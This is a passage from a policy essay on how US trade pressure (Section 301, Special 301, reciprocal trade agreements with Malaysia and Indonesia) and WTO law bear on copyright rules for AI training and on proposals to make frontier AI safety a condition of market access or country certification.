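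Bilateral pressure on Brazil had mixed results. In 1985 the United States opened a case against Brazil's policy of reserving its computer market for local firms, and in November 1987 President Reagan announced tariffs on $105 million of Brazilian goods. The next month Brazil passed a law protecting software by copyright, and the tariffs never took effect. The dispute over medicines went more slowly. The United States did impose tariffs in that dispute, and less than two years later, in 1990, Brazil's new president promised a patent law and USTR lifted them. Brazil's Congress did not pass the law until 1996, by which time TRIPS also required one. The tariffs won a promise quickly, but it is hard to say whether they or the treaty produced the law.

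China faced the largest campaign. USTR threatened it with tariffs over intellectual property in 1991, 1995 and 1996, and each time the two governments reached an agreement around the deadline. China joined the Berne Convention after the first agreement. The later agreements dealt mainly with factories that copied discs, and the need for repeated threats suggests that enforcement fell off between them.

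In August 2017 USTR opened a much broader investigation into China's pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology. It put tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese imports in 2018. According to the law firm White & Case's 2019 note *US Trade Representative Initiates Section 301 Investigation of France's Digital Services Tax*, USTR then put tariffs on another $200 billion of imports, citing both China's failure to change its practices and its retaliation. In March 2019 China passed a foreign investment law that bans officials from forcing technology transfers. The two governments signed the Phase One deal, which has a long chapter on intellectual property, in January 2020.

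China revised its patent and copyright laws later that year. The new copyright law raised the maximum damages a court can award without proof of loss from 500,000 to 5 million yuan. Officials had been working on the copyright revision since about 2012, so the tariffs probably only sped it up and shaped some details. China bought less than 60% of the American exports it had promised to buy. In October 2025 USTR opened another case, listed in its *Section 301 Investigations*, into whether China had kept its Phase One commitments.

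### Two WTO rulings on Section 301

The WTO's dispute rules forbid a member to decide for itself that another has broken a WTO agreement and then punish it. The EU challenged Section 301 on this ground in 1998 (DS152), objecting that the statute's deadlines could make USTR reach a finding before a WTO panel had finished.

In its December 1999 report, the panel compared WTO members to two farmers who agree to take their boundary disputes to the police and the courts, after which one puts up a sign warning that trespassers may be shot. The sign does harm even if nobody fires, because the neighbour stops farming near the fence. On this reasoning, the statute alone would probably have breached WTO rules. But the American government had promised, in a statement approved by Congress and again before the panel, to base any finding of a WTO breach on the outcome of WTO proceedings. The panel cleared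 the law on condition that the United States kept this promise.

In 2018 China challenged the tariffs themselves at the WTO, in case DS543. The United States defended them as protecting public morals, since it regarded China's practices as a kind of theft. In September 2020 the panel ruled against the United States. It found that the tariffs applied only to China and exceeded the rates the United States had promised in the WTO, and that the United States had not adequately explained how taxing the products it chose protected public morals.

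The United States appealed in October 2020, when the Appellate Body could no longer hear cases. The appeal stopped WTO members from adopting the report, so the ruling has no legal force and the tariffs stayed. China had already imposed tariffs in response. Together, the two cases leave Section 301 formally lawful as long as Washington waits for the WTO, but there is no working way to make it wait.

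### What Malaysia and Indonesia promised

Since 2025 the United States has used tariff threats to negotiate Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, in which the partner accepts a long list of commitments in exchange for a lower tariff than the president first announced. *Malaysia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) dates from 26 October 2025. Indonesia's president signed *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Republic of Indonesia* in Washington on 19 February 2026.

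| Subject | Malaysia, main text | Indonesia, main text and specific commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | Robust protection and effective enforcement | The same, plus named treaties to ratify and changes to patent and copyright law |
| Copyright exceptions | No specific promise | Steps to clarify that two articles meet the three-step test |
| American digital services | No discrimination, with a note preserving the right to regulate in the public interest | No discrimination, without that note |
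| News publishers | No specific promise | No duty on American platforms to support them through paid licences, user data or profit-sharing |
| Digital trade deals with others that jeopardise essential US interests | Must consult the United States first | Must communicate with the United States first |
| Notice to leave | 180 days | 30 days |

Under the Indonesian text, Indonesia must extend copyright in films, software and sound recordings from fifty years to seventy, make it a crime to record a film in a cinema without permission, and resolve the complaints in the latest Special 301 report. Watch lists can therefore matter a great deal once they become part of a tariff negotiation.

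Indonesia's promise on exceptions concerns Articles 43 and 44 of its copyright law. American copyright owners have complained for years about Article 43, which allows some non-commercial sharing online. The agreement repeats the three conditions of the TRIPS test almost word for word, but Indonesia promises only to take steps to "clarify" that the two articles comply. The promise does not mention AI training. If Indonesia passed a separate exception modelled on Japan's, the United States would have to rely on the general duty to protect intellectual property, or on Indonesia's promise to fully implement the Berne Convention and the WIPO Copyright Treaty.

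The clause on news publishers pushes the other way. In 2024 an Indonesian presidential regulation required large platforms to support journalism by means that the agreement now rules out. The clause covers American "digital services providers (platform services)", which plainly includes Google's search engine and Meta's social networks. It is less clear whether the clause would also stop Indonesia from making these companies pay for newspaper articles they use in AI training. Indonesia would have to expect the United States to object to such a payment. A firm that supplied only a chatbot would have a weaker claim to the exemption than Google.

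Under TRIPS, Indonesia would have to give authors from every WTO member the longer copyright term it promised to Americans. The exemption of American platforms from paying publishers is not intellectual property protection, so Indonesia could still make Chinese or European platforms pay, subject to its other trade commitments. Bilateral pressure of this kind can make copyright terms more uniform while making the rules on paying publishers less so.

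The agreements are easy to break. They provide no panel or other neutral body to settle disputes. A government that believes the other has failed to comply can, after consultations where practicable, act under its own domestic law. Both texts also leave each side free to impose more tariffs over unfair trade practices or national security. For the United States, that means returning to Section 301.

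Neither text sets safety duties for frontier AI. Both restrict demands for source code, with exceptions for regulators' investigations. Their export-control articles are the most relevant to AI training, because frontier training needs advanced American chips. Malaysia agreed to align with all American export controls in force and to stop its companies from undermining them. Washington may take Malaysia's cooperation on security into account when it applies its controls. Malaysia has become a large host of data centres, so this gives Washington leverage over where training can happen. The article does not oblige Malaysia to check what developers train there.

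### The Supreme Court's ruling and the new tariffs

President Trump set the original "reciprocal" tariffs in April 2025 by declaring an emergency under a 1977 law. In Executive Order 14257, he announced rates of 24% for Malaysia and 32% for Indonesia, and both later fell to 19%. On 20 February 2026, the day after the Indonesian signing, the US Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency law does not authorise tariffs.

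Malaysia and Indonesia had made their promises to get a lower reciprocal tariff rate, and the ruling eliminated those tariffs. The agreements also let the United States cancel the deal and bring back the rate in Executive Order 14257 if the partner signs certain trade agreements with other countries. After the ruling, the United States could no longer carry out that threat as written.

The administration replaced the tariffs in steps. It first imposed a temporary 10% import tax on most of the world, so countries with a deal paid much the same as countries without one. In July it announced double-digit Section 301 tariffs on imports from more than 60 countries, accusing them of failing to enforce bans on goods made with forced labour (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, Associated Press). USTR had opened the investigations behind these tariffs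 on 12 March, a little over four months earlier.

A second set of cases has moved more slowly. On 25 November USTR found that 14 economies had built up too much manufacturing capacity and that this burdened American commerce (USTR, 2026). The investigation began on 11 March and drew more than 1,070 written comments and testimony from nearly 140 witnesses (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). The tariffs are still proposals, with comments due on 5 January 2027 and hearings on 25 January.

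The proposed rates look like an attempt to restore the tariffs the court struck down. India faces up to 25%, or 17% if it signs a reciprocal trade agreement that answers USTR's findings. The figure for China takes account of a 20% rate from the arrangement that Presidents Trump and Xi reached in October 2025. For the EU, Financial News reports a rate of 15% after deducting the standard tariff, which matches the level the two sides agreed in August 2025. *USA hotar EU-handeln igen* (Elvis Nilsson, 2026), a Swedish commentary, describes an increase from 15% to 20% for the affected industries, which would breach that deal.

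The ruling weakened American leverage for several months and changed its form. A president can no longer set a new tariff overnight by declaring an emergency; USTR must first complete an investigation. But Section 301 has survived legal challenges for decades and sets no ceiling on the rate. The United States can also ask for more than a remedy for the stated grievance. India's discount is in return for a trade agreement, and the earlier agreements covered copyright and digital rules as well as factories.

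The November findings also named Malaysia and Indonesia, which had already signed agreements. The agreements allow this, but governments still deciding whether to sign will have noticed that signing did not keep either country from being named.

### The announced investigation of the EU

The dispute with the EU is the most likely to reach AI rules. In December 2025 USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies in response to EU digital rules. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists some of the companies USTR named, including the German software maker SAP and the French AI developer Mistral. The United States could therefore use Section 301 to penalise a European AI company to change European digital law.

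In April 2026 Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, told a House committee he hoped for "outcomes" on digital regulation from South Korea, Australia and the EU (The Korea Times, 2026). In June President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries that planned new digital services taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In July American lawmakers asked for an investigation of two EU laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). The first restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors, and the second governs how platforms handle illegal and harmful content.

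On 23 July the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for steering users of its search engine and app store towards its own services. The next day Trump used social media to announce an immediate investigation into the "robbing" of American companies. He promised a substantial tariff and predicted that the fines would be "entirely reversed".

USTR does not appear to have published a formal notice opening that case by early December. It took up other complaints about the EU instead. In August the United States pressed the EU to ease laws that make large firms responsible for harm in their supply chains (CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026)). In the autumn USTR began to examine the EU's tax on carbon-intensive imports (Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade*). The tariffs proposed in November concern European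 manufacturing. Elvis Nilsson's 1 December account of the quarrels between Brussels and Washington covers steel, chip-making machines and the new tariffs, but not a digital case.

Neither the AI Act nor copyright appears in the announcement. Trump objected to fines, and the lawmakers' request was about competition and online content. The statute would let USTR add AI rules to a digital case, and the EU's copyright duties for model developers would be an obvious target for American technology companies. The United States has not yet challenged those duties in a formal trade case.

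American officials have pressed the EU more informally over the AI Act. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission to object to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models, which includes a chapter on copyright. The Commission published the code in July, and the Act's duties for these models began to apply on schedule in August.

### Opposite requests in the 2026 Special 301 review

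American companies disagree about what their government should ask of other countries. The International Intellectual Property Alliance (IIPA) represents trade associations for film, music, book publishing and video games. In the 2026 review it wanted USTR to press foreign governments to keep copyright exceptions for AI training narrow and to leave room for licensing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, wanted USTR to oppose foreign laws that restrict such uses or make technology companies pay for content.

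Both groups rely on the same treaties. The IIPA and the Copyright Alliance argue from the three-step test. The CCIA has argued for years that laws making platforms pay for news snippets breach the Berne Convention, which makes only one exception compulsory, the one for quotation. This argument is good for snippets but much weaker for training, because a developer copies whole articles and quotes nothing to anyone.

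India's proposed compulsory licence would suit neither group, because the IIPA's members would lose the right to refuse to license their work and the CCIA's members would have to pay royalties that Japan does not require. Both groups could ask Washington to oppose it, but for opposite reasons, so a negotiator who got India to drop the plan would then have to say what should replace it.

The Special 301 review favours copyright owners because its criteria are whether a country adequately protects intellectual property and gives fair market access to Americans who depend on it. A technology company would have to interpret those criteria broadly to complain that foreign copyright is too strict. Its complaint fits better under the ordinary Section 301 procedure, where "unreasonable" covers almost any burden on American commerce.

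The White House has leaned towards AI developers on training. When Trump presented his AI plan in July 2025, he said a successful programme could not pay for every article or book a model learns from. A few months earlier, OpenAI had asked the government to stop other countries from imposing their copyright rules on American AI companies. But an appeals court has ruled for the copyright owner against ROSS Intelligence, and it would be awkward for USTR to tell Australia or India that free training is the American standard while American courts still disagree about it.

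### Whether pressure raises standards and whether it lasts

In the 1980s, American pressure raised foreign copyright standards because the important American lobbies agreed. Software companies and film studios were both losing money to copying, and few American firms wanted weaker copyright abroad. On AI training, the software industry has changed sides. Negotiators of the Indonesian agreement dealt with this by giving studios longer copyright terms and a reference to the three-step test, giving platforms relief from paying publishers, and leaving out the question on which their interests conflict. This fits the view that pressure follows domestic lobbies, though opposing lobbies can each win on issues where they do not conflict.

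On frontier safety, American officials have objected to EU rules they consider too heavy, but there has been no comparable campaign to get countries with data centres and no safety law to adopt one. The United States would have trouble demanding this without a federal frontier law of its own. If Congress enacted one, the United States could use Section 301 to promote similar rules abroad. The statute is worded loosely enough that USTR could plausibly call it unreasonable for a foreign government to let developers train without precautions, since this might give them an unfair cost advantage over American developers.

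The digital services taxes are a modern test of durability. USTR opened a case against France in July 2019 (*Initiation of a Section 301 Investigation of France's Digital Services Tax*) and against ten other jurisdictions in 2020. In March 2021 it ended the cases against Brazil, the Czech Republic, the EU and Indonesia because they had not adopted the taxes under investigation. France, Britain, Italy, Spain, Austria, Turkey and India had adopted theirs. USTR approved tariffs against these seven countries but suspended the tariffs before they took effect, and later agreed to let most of the countries keep their taxes until a global tax treaty replaced them. The treaty never came into force, and France and Britain still collect their taxes. Canada gave way in 2025, when the United States threatened their entire trade relationship.

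Size explains part of the difference. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, while European countries can share the damage and negotiate through the EU. It is also easier to stop a government from adopting a law than to make it repeal one that raises revenue. Most countries have yet to legislate on AI training, so a threat could still have a large effect, mostly by discouraging them from adopting rules that the threatening government dislikes.

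ITIF itself doubts that promises are enough. In March 2026 it complained that countries that had committed to non-discrimination kept proposing discriminatory digital rules, and it wanted Section 301 cases "to back up those commitments". That supports more pressure, but it also suggests that the effect fades unless somebody keeps watching. Korea's copyright reforms lasted because Korean companies came to benefit from them. A country that hosts data centres mainly because its rules are loose would have no such reason to keep stricter ones.

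A threat works best when its target expects that giving in will end it, and recent American conduct has weakened that expectation. Washington agreed to cut its 50% tariffs on European steel and aluminium, but according to Elvis Nilsson it has cut only about three-quarters of them. The European Commission must report to the European Parliament by the end of the year on how the 2025 deal has gone, and the Parliament could vote to withdraw the EU's zero tariffs on American goods.

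Chips give the United States more leverage than steel tariffs do, and using that leverage has already angered allies. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would direct the administration to threaten allied countries with export bans if they sold China certain equipment for making advanced chips. Its main target is ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the United States could not dictate terms to the Netherlands. At the end of November the EU's trade ministers backed him in principle, then decided it was too early to discuss how Europe should respond.

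## The case for market-access rules on models trained abroad

Tariff threats work only if another government changes its law. A country with a large market can instead impose a market-access condition, a rule that products must meet to be sold there, wherever they were made. The EU already does this for frontier safety, and its Parliament wants to do it for copyright. The case for such rules depends partly on how easily developers can escape a strict copyright law by training elsewhere, and on whether any have done so.

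### Why a developer can train abroad and sell at home

Suppose a photographer in Paris sues a developer that copied her pictures onto servers in Virginia. Poesen, in *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI*, explains that a court in the EU would apply the law of the country for which she claims protection. If she relies on French copyright, she loses, because it forbids only copying that takes place in France. She could rely on American copyright instead, but the developer would plead fair use.

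Selling the finished model in France is a separate act from training it. If the model contains no copy of her pictures, selling it does not copy them. Whether copyright law covers the sale therefore depends largely on whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. Courts in London and Munich gave different answers to that question within a week of each other in November 2025.

The London case began when Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability told the court that all its training computers were in two Amazon data centres in the United States and that none of its British staff had worked on training, according to a 2023 ruling quoted in *The Need for Standardization in TRIPS Exhaustion Policy*. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted there was no evidence of training in Britain and dropped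 that part of its claim, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* reports.

British law has long treated an imported article as an "infringing copy" if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. The rule stops a publisher from printing a pirated edition in a country with weak copyright and shipping it to London. Getty's remaining argument was that the rule also covers AI models. The judge agreed that an article can be intangible, as Wilkins (2025) notes in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*. But she rejected the claim because, according to Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the models do not store reproductions of the works used to train them.

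Getty argues that a product can be an infringing copy without containing a copy. The judge allowed an appeal in December 2025 because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt 2025), and Getty took it to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*). If Getty wins, Britain will have a market-access rule on AI training that Parliament never voted for. The rule would probably affect downloaded models more than chatbots that run on foreign servers, since it is hard to argue that anyone imports the chatbots.

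GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT could repeat almost word for word in answer to simple prompts. The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that a memorised text is a reproduction. OpenAI's appeal is pending before the Munich Court of Appeals.

GEMA has since won another case, in which the court also accepted jurisdiction over acts in the United States. Only collecting societies can use that route, and only where there is a link to a German case. The court held that a model on German servers infringes copyright if it has memorised the works, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*. This judgment is not final either.

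The German approach would help the writers of famous songs, because models tend to memorise texts that appear many times in their training data. A photographer whose picture appeared once would have trouble showing that it is in the model. For most works, whether the owner has a claim still depends on where the copying took place.

### Whether developers have moved their training

Rättzén (2024), in *Location Is All You Need*, concludes that training models in countries with looser copyright rules is a loophole in international copyright, and an easy one to use because companies can rent servers for the data almost anywhere. Rättzén had not seen any developer relocate for this reason, but said it was perhaps only a matter of time.

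OpenAI told the US patent office several years ago that copyright barriers could drive innovation to countries with looser rules. IPWatchdog's *Is AI's Copyright World Flat, or Will AI Flatten the Copyright World?* quotes this warning and asks whether offshoring AI training is a real plan or an argument to persuade lawmakers.

The evidence so far favours the second explanation. The largest known training sites outside China are mostly in the United States, such as OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, and xAI's in Memphis. If copyright decided where companies train, the largest training runs should have gone to Japan and Singapore, whose statutes allow copying most clearly. American developers have stayed in the country despite dozens of lawsuits and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Chips, electricity, staff and capital seem to matter more than the difference between Japanese law and fair use.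 Stability's choice of American data centres fits this too, because Amazon had large clusters of chips to rent there.

This evidence is limited because a company that moved its copying to avoid lawsuits would have no reason to announce it. Collecting and cleaning text also needs far fewer machines than training, so a developer could move that work without building anything outsiders would notice. American developers have not yet lost a case that would force them to decide whether to move it. A ruling like the one against ROSS Intelligence, but against a frontier developer, would be a much better test.

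The lobbying argument has also changed. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) argues that countries that restrict data mining lose the chance to develop models that understand their own culture and language. This is plausible for libraries and archives, which may be afraid to digitise local material if the law is unclear. It is less convincing for material already online, because a developer in Texas can train on Polish web pages whether or not Poland allows it. Biga accepts that easier access for developers means smaller direct benefits for owners, and considers the EU's opt-out a reasonable compromise.

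There is even less sign of movement over safety rules, since a company cannot avoid Europe's or New York's by training somewhere else.

Differences between national copyright laws matter even if no developer relocates. A developer that has always trained in California can sell its model in Berlin, competing with a German company that had to leave every work whose owner objected out of its training data. European officials worry at least as much about this as about developers leaving.

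### The EU's copyright duty for models trained elsewhere

The AI Act's duty to have a copyright policy applies wherever the developer trained the model, according to Recital 106 in the Act's explanatory preamble. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes the aim as preventing regulatory arbitrage and keeping conditions equal for developers who sell in the EU.

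Lawyers disagree about how much this achieves. Rättzén treats the Act as extending the EU's data-mining rules to training in other countries. Several scholars whom Poesen discusses agree, arguing that a duty to write a compliance policy would be pointless if those rules did not apply abroad.

Poesen is not convinced, arguing that the Act requires only a policy and that a recital cannot change which country's copyright law governs copying in Virginia. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, describes the same tension between an Act that covers any model offered in the EU and copyright law that depends on where the copying takes place. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* concludes that a company that trains a model elsewhere and only sells it in the EU has not breached the EU's data-mining exception, since it did no data mining in Europe.

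The sceptics have the better reading of the text, but the duty can still matter. Suppose a developer in Texas ignores every opt-out. It may not have infringed European copyright, and an author in Lyon could not use the AI Act to claim damages from it. But the European Commission could find that the company has no adequate policy and fine it. The Act therefore sets a condition of sale, which the Commission enforces, and leaves infringement to the law of the place where the copying happened.

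Some evidence suggests that the condition influences companies abroad. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others signed the Commission's code of practice, whose copyright chapter commits them to obey robots.txt when they collect training data. Most of that collection happens outside the EU. But xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Both kept selling in the EU, because the code is only one way to show compliance. A promise to obey robots.txt is also cheap compared with paying for licences.

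The European Parliament's resolution of 10 March 2026 calls for EU copyright law to apply to every generative AI system on the EU market, wherever its developer trained it. Providers that failed to meet the EU's transparency requirements would face a rebuttable presumption of infringement. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Parliament justified this by pointing to the cultural and creative sectors, which it said account for about 4% of the EU's value added and eight million jobs. Only the Commission can propose such a law.

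The plan would turn a condition of sale into liability for copying that was lawful where it happened. How much that would cost developers depends on what EU law requires, and the first opinion on this at the EU's Court of Justice favours them. In the Hungarian case, the news website publisher Like Company is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court before it rules, recommended that the judges not answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles.

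Advocate General Szpunar added, for completeness, that the data-mining exception generally permits the training of language models (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). In his view, the three-step test does not require a narrower reading. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) places training outside the EU among the hypothetical matters, and he gives only a provisional view on some of these. The judges are still deliberating and need not follow him.

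If they agree with him, extending EU copyright to training abroad would require a developer in Japan to respect opt-outs but not to license everything else. The AI Act's policy duty already encourages the developer to follow much the same rule, but under the extension copyright owners could sue.

### Other ways to attach the law to a model

Poesen considers several rules that courts or legislators could use in place of the present one. Suppose a Japanese company copies pages from French servers, trains a model on them in Virginia and sells it in Italy:

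| What decides which law applies | Law for this model | How people could exploit the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Place of training, as now | American | The developer moves its servers |
| Location of the server that held the works | French | Owners put their works on servers in a country with strict copyright |
| Developer's home country | Japanese | The developer moves its residence |
| Place where the harm is felt | Italian, and that of every other country of sale | Hard to exploit, but many laws apply at once |

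Poesen thinks the last of these may be more fruitful, or alternatively a rule that lets courts weigh several connections together, such as the infringer's home, the place of copying and the place of damage. Such a rule would give fairer results in unusual cases, but a developer could not know the result before training, when it matters most.

Rättzén suggests a precedent from patent law. A company with a patented process for making a drug once had a similar problem, because a rival could use the process in a country without the patent and export the drug. Article 28 of TRIPS lets the patent owner stop imports of a product made directly by the patented process. Rättzén proposes that governments revise the copyright treaties in the same way, so that unlawful training affects the right to import the model.

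The rule on process patents is the best precedent for a trade treaty on models trained abroad, and unlike the EU's approach, such a treaty would rest on agreement among governments. But it would give authors much more power than patent owners have. A process patent has one owner and covers only the countries where that owner has applied for it, whereas copyright arises automatically in nearly every country. A model may depend on millions of works, so any one of their authors could block its sale. The treaty would probably have to replace the right to block imports with a right to payment. It would also need the kind of consensus that governments have failed to reach on copyright exceptions for training.

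Rättzén also considers regulating what models produce. A chatbot's answer reaches users in their own country, so the territorial problem mostly disappears. Szpunar takes a similar approach in his advice in the Hungarian case. He thinks a chatbot that retrieves a news article may infringe the publisher's right if it got past a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The publisher could win such a case without knowing where Google trained its models. However, rules on output give nothing to an author whose book was used to train a model that never repeats a sentence of it.

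### Certifying countries instead of models

Conditions of sale come too late for frontier safety if someone steals a dangerous model, or its developers lose control of it, before it reaches the market.

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose using trade restrictions to regulate training itself. Governments would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards for overseeing AI. The organisation would certify countries, rather than companies or models, based on whether each government supervises its developers properly. Member states would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. To keep its own certificate, a country might have to enforce both the import and export bans, so that nobody could profit by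 trading with uncertified countries.

The proposal borrows from existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines. The United States also assesses governments against the organization's standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot open new routes to the United States. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. In both systems each government keeps control of its own inspectors, and pressure from abroad gives it a reason to use them well.

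Market-access rules on models trained abroad would deal with arbitrage better than rules on products. A developer that moved to a country with no safety law would lose its export markets, and perhaps its supply of chips, however good its finished model was. The rules would also end the advantage of governments that attract data centres by promising not to regulate them.

Enforcing the import ban looks much harder. Customs officers can tell which country an aircraft comes from, but not whether a washing machine's designer used an uncertified model. As more companies use AI for ordinary design and office work, the ban would cover almost everything a country exports. The threat would be powerful, but a government would hesitate to carry it out over another country's lack of an inspection regime. A ban limited to AI models and services would be easier to apply and more credible. The chip controls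 may matter more than either ban.

The members would also have to include the countries that train frontier models. The United States has no federal frontier law, so a strict organisation could hardly certify it today. An EU ban on American goods made with AI is not realistic, given how Washington has responded to much smaller digital rules. The Financial Action Task Force avoided this problem because the governments of the largest financial centres founded it in 1989 and put pressure on smaller ones later. An AI organisation's certificates would not mean much unless at least the United States were similarly among its founders. No government has yet adopted the import ban.

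### Objections to reaching abroad

The most direct case against these rules comes from Britain, where the Intellectual Property Office has consulted on whether to apply copyright rules to models trained overseas. In *Against Extraterritorial Reach*, Shemtov (2026) argues against doing so. Such rules are hard to reconcile with public international law, under which states mostly regulate conduct on their own territory, and with the territorial character of copyright. Shemtov takes the EU's AI Act as evidence that using market access to export copyright standards has an uncertain legal basis and may not achieve its purpose. Shemtov also argues that adopting such rules would discourage investment in Britain and risk its access to advanced models.

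The legal objection is strong against the Parliament's plan and weaker against the AI Act as it stands. A state that makes an American company liable for copying in Virginia is judging an act on American soil, whereas one that sets conditions for selling a product within its borders is regulating its own market, as governments routinely do with food, medicines and cars. The EU's privacy law takes the same approach, and the EU has applied it to foreign companies since 2018.

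Market size matters a great deal for both investment and access. The EU has about 450 million people, and few developers want to give up that market. Britain has about 70 million. But even the EU has lost products. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its new models that handle images as well as text from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main worry was privacy law, not copyright, and it continued to offer text models there. A smaller country that set stricter conditions than the EU could expect to lose products more often, and would have little influence over where anyone trained.

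Rättzén raises a different worry, that many countries might follow the EU. This happened with privacy law, where California, Brazil, China and several others adopted rules that reach foreign companies. Brazil has already signalled that it may do the same for AI and copyright. For a single training run, a developer might then have to respect opt-outs under EU rules, pay royalties in India and obtain licences in Australia.

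These laws would be burdensome but would not contradict each other, because a developer that licensed every work would probably satisfy them all. Companies would probably either follow the rules of the strictest large market or train separate models for separate markets at great cost. The first outcome would be a kind of harmonization, at a level the strictest market chose without anyone else's consent. Japan's permissive law would remain in force, but it would help only companies that sold mainly in Japan and similarly permissive markets. A government that passed a permissive law to attract developers might reasonably object.

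### Claims at the WTO

If it did object, TRIPS would help less than it seems to. Its national-treatment rule, which Wolters Kluwer thinks the Parliament's plan may breach, applies only "with regard to the protection of intellectual property", and a footnote defines protection to include matters such as the availability, scope and enforcement of the rights. A developer accused of copying novels would be defending itself against those rights.

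The developer's government might object to the plan on the ground that the developer owns intellectual property, including the copyright in its code. But the plan would leave the protection of the code unchanged, and copyright has never included a right to sell. A government can ban a film while the studio keeps the copyright, and the Berne Convention expressly lets governments control the circulation of works. The plan would also treat a French company that trained in Virginia the same as an American company that trained there.

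National treatment could even leave foreign developers worse off. If the EU's register accepted only European books, or paid only European authors, American novelists would have a good complaint. The EU would have to include them, and developers would owe money to more people.

One TRIPS clause might give a developer's government a ground for attacking the presumption of infringement. Article 41 requires members to apply their enforcement procedures in a way that avoids barriers to legitimate trade and prevents abuse. The EU would reply that companies can rebut the presumption, and that TRIPS lets courts make defendants in some patent cases prove that they used a different process. The EU would probably win, but no panel has decided a similar case.

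The developer's government would do better to rely on the WTO's services agreement, GATS. The EU promised in the 1990s to open much of its market for computer services, although negotiators drew up the categories long before chatbots. A complainant would argue that European developers already train under EU rules, so the new duty falls mainly on foreigners. But the EU would apply the same standard to both, and under a note to the national-treatment article, members need not compensate foreigners for disadvantages that come simply from being foreign. The existing duty to have a policy would probably survive a challenge. The Parliament's plan is more vulnerable, because foreign companies could be liable in Europe for training they completed years before.

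The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers rules on goods, such as a car or a phone with a model inside, but probably not a chatbot used over the internet. It forbids regulations that restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate purpose, such as human safety or national security. A test of whether a model helps people make weapons would fit these terms well. A rule on whether the developer guarded the model properly during training fits less easily, because the agreement covers production methods only if they relate to the product's characteristics, and poor security during training may leave the model itself unchanged.

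Trager and colleagues' certificates would face the hardest legal challenge, because they treat similar products differently based on their country of origin, which both the goods and the services agreements generally forbid. The members could rely on the exceptions for protecting human life, and perhaps on those for national security.

A dispute about shrimp imports is a close precedent. In 1989 the United States passed a law banning imports of shrimp caught with nets that drown sea turtles, and it later applied the ban to any country it had not certified as protecting them. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a country could in principle restrict imports for such a reason, but it ruled against the way the United States had done it. The United States had required other countries to adopt essentially its own programme. It had also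 negotiated a treaty with countries in the Americas and given those around the Caribbean three years to adapt, but it gave the four complainants only four months and held no serious negotiations with them.

The United States kept the ban but applied it differently. It began certifying countries whose protection was comparably effective, even if their methods differed, and opened talks with governments around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia challenged the new version and lost in 2001. An AI certificate modeled on this approach would have to accept different national laws that achieve similar safety, and its founders would have to make a genuine offer to negotiate with every country they meant to shut out, including China.

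## The case against: why safety rules for frontier AI may not fit a trade treaty

TRIPS requires governments to give authors and inventors rights, which the owners then mostly enforce themselves. A treaty on frontier AI safety would require governments to supervise a few companies closely enough to prevent accidents, thefts and misuse. Sceptics argue that machinery built for intellectual property would work badly for this kind of supervision, and that trade law can hinder the governments that already regulate AI.

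### Who would lobby for the rule, and who would enforce it

Pfizer, IBM and the other companies behind TRIPS expected to earn money in every country that complied, so they had a reason to draft text, lobby governments and keep reporting the countries that fell short. Enforcement also cost governments fairly little, because a film studio that finds a factory copying its discs can sue the factory. Safety rules lack both commercial backers and private enforcement. If a rule prevents a disaster, the people it saves never find out. Nobody can sue over the theft of a model before it happens, and outsiders rarely know how well a developer guards its models.

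Some developers do want rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. A company that already pays for careful testing gains if a treaty makes its foreign rivals pay for it too, much as American software firms gained when Brazil gave software legal protection.

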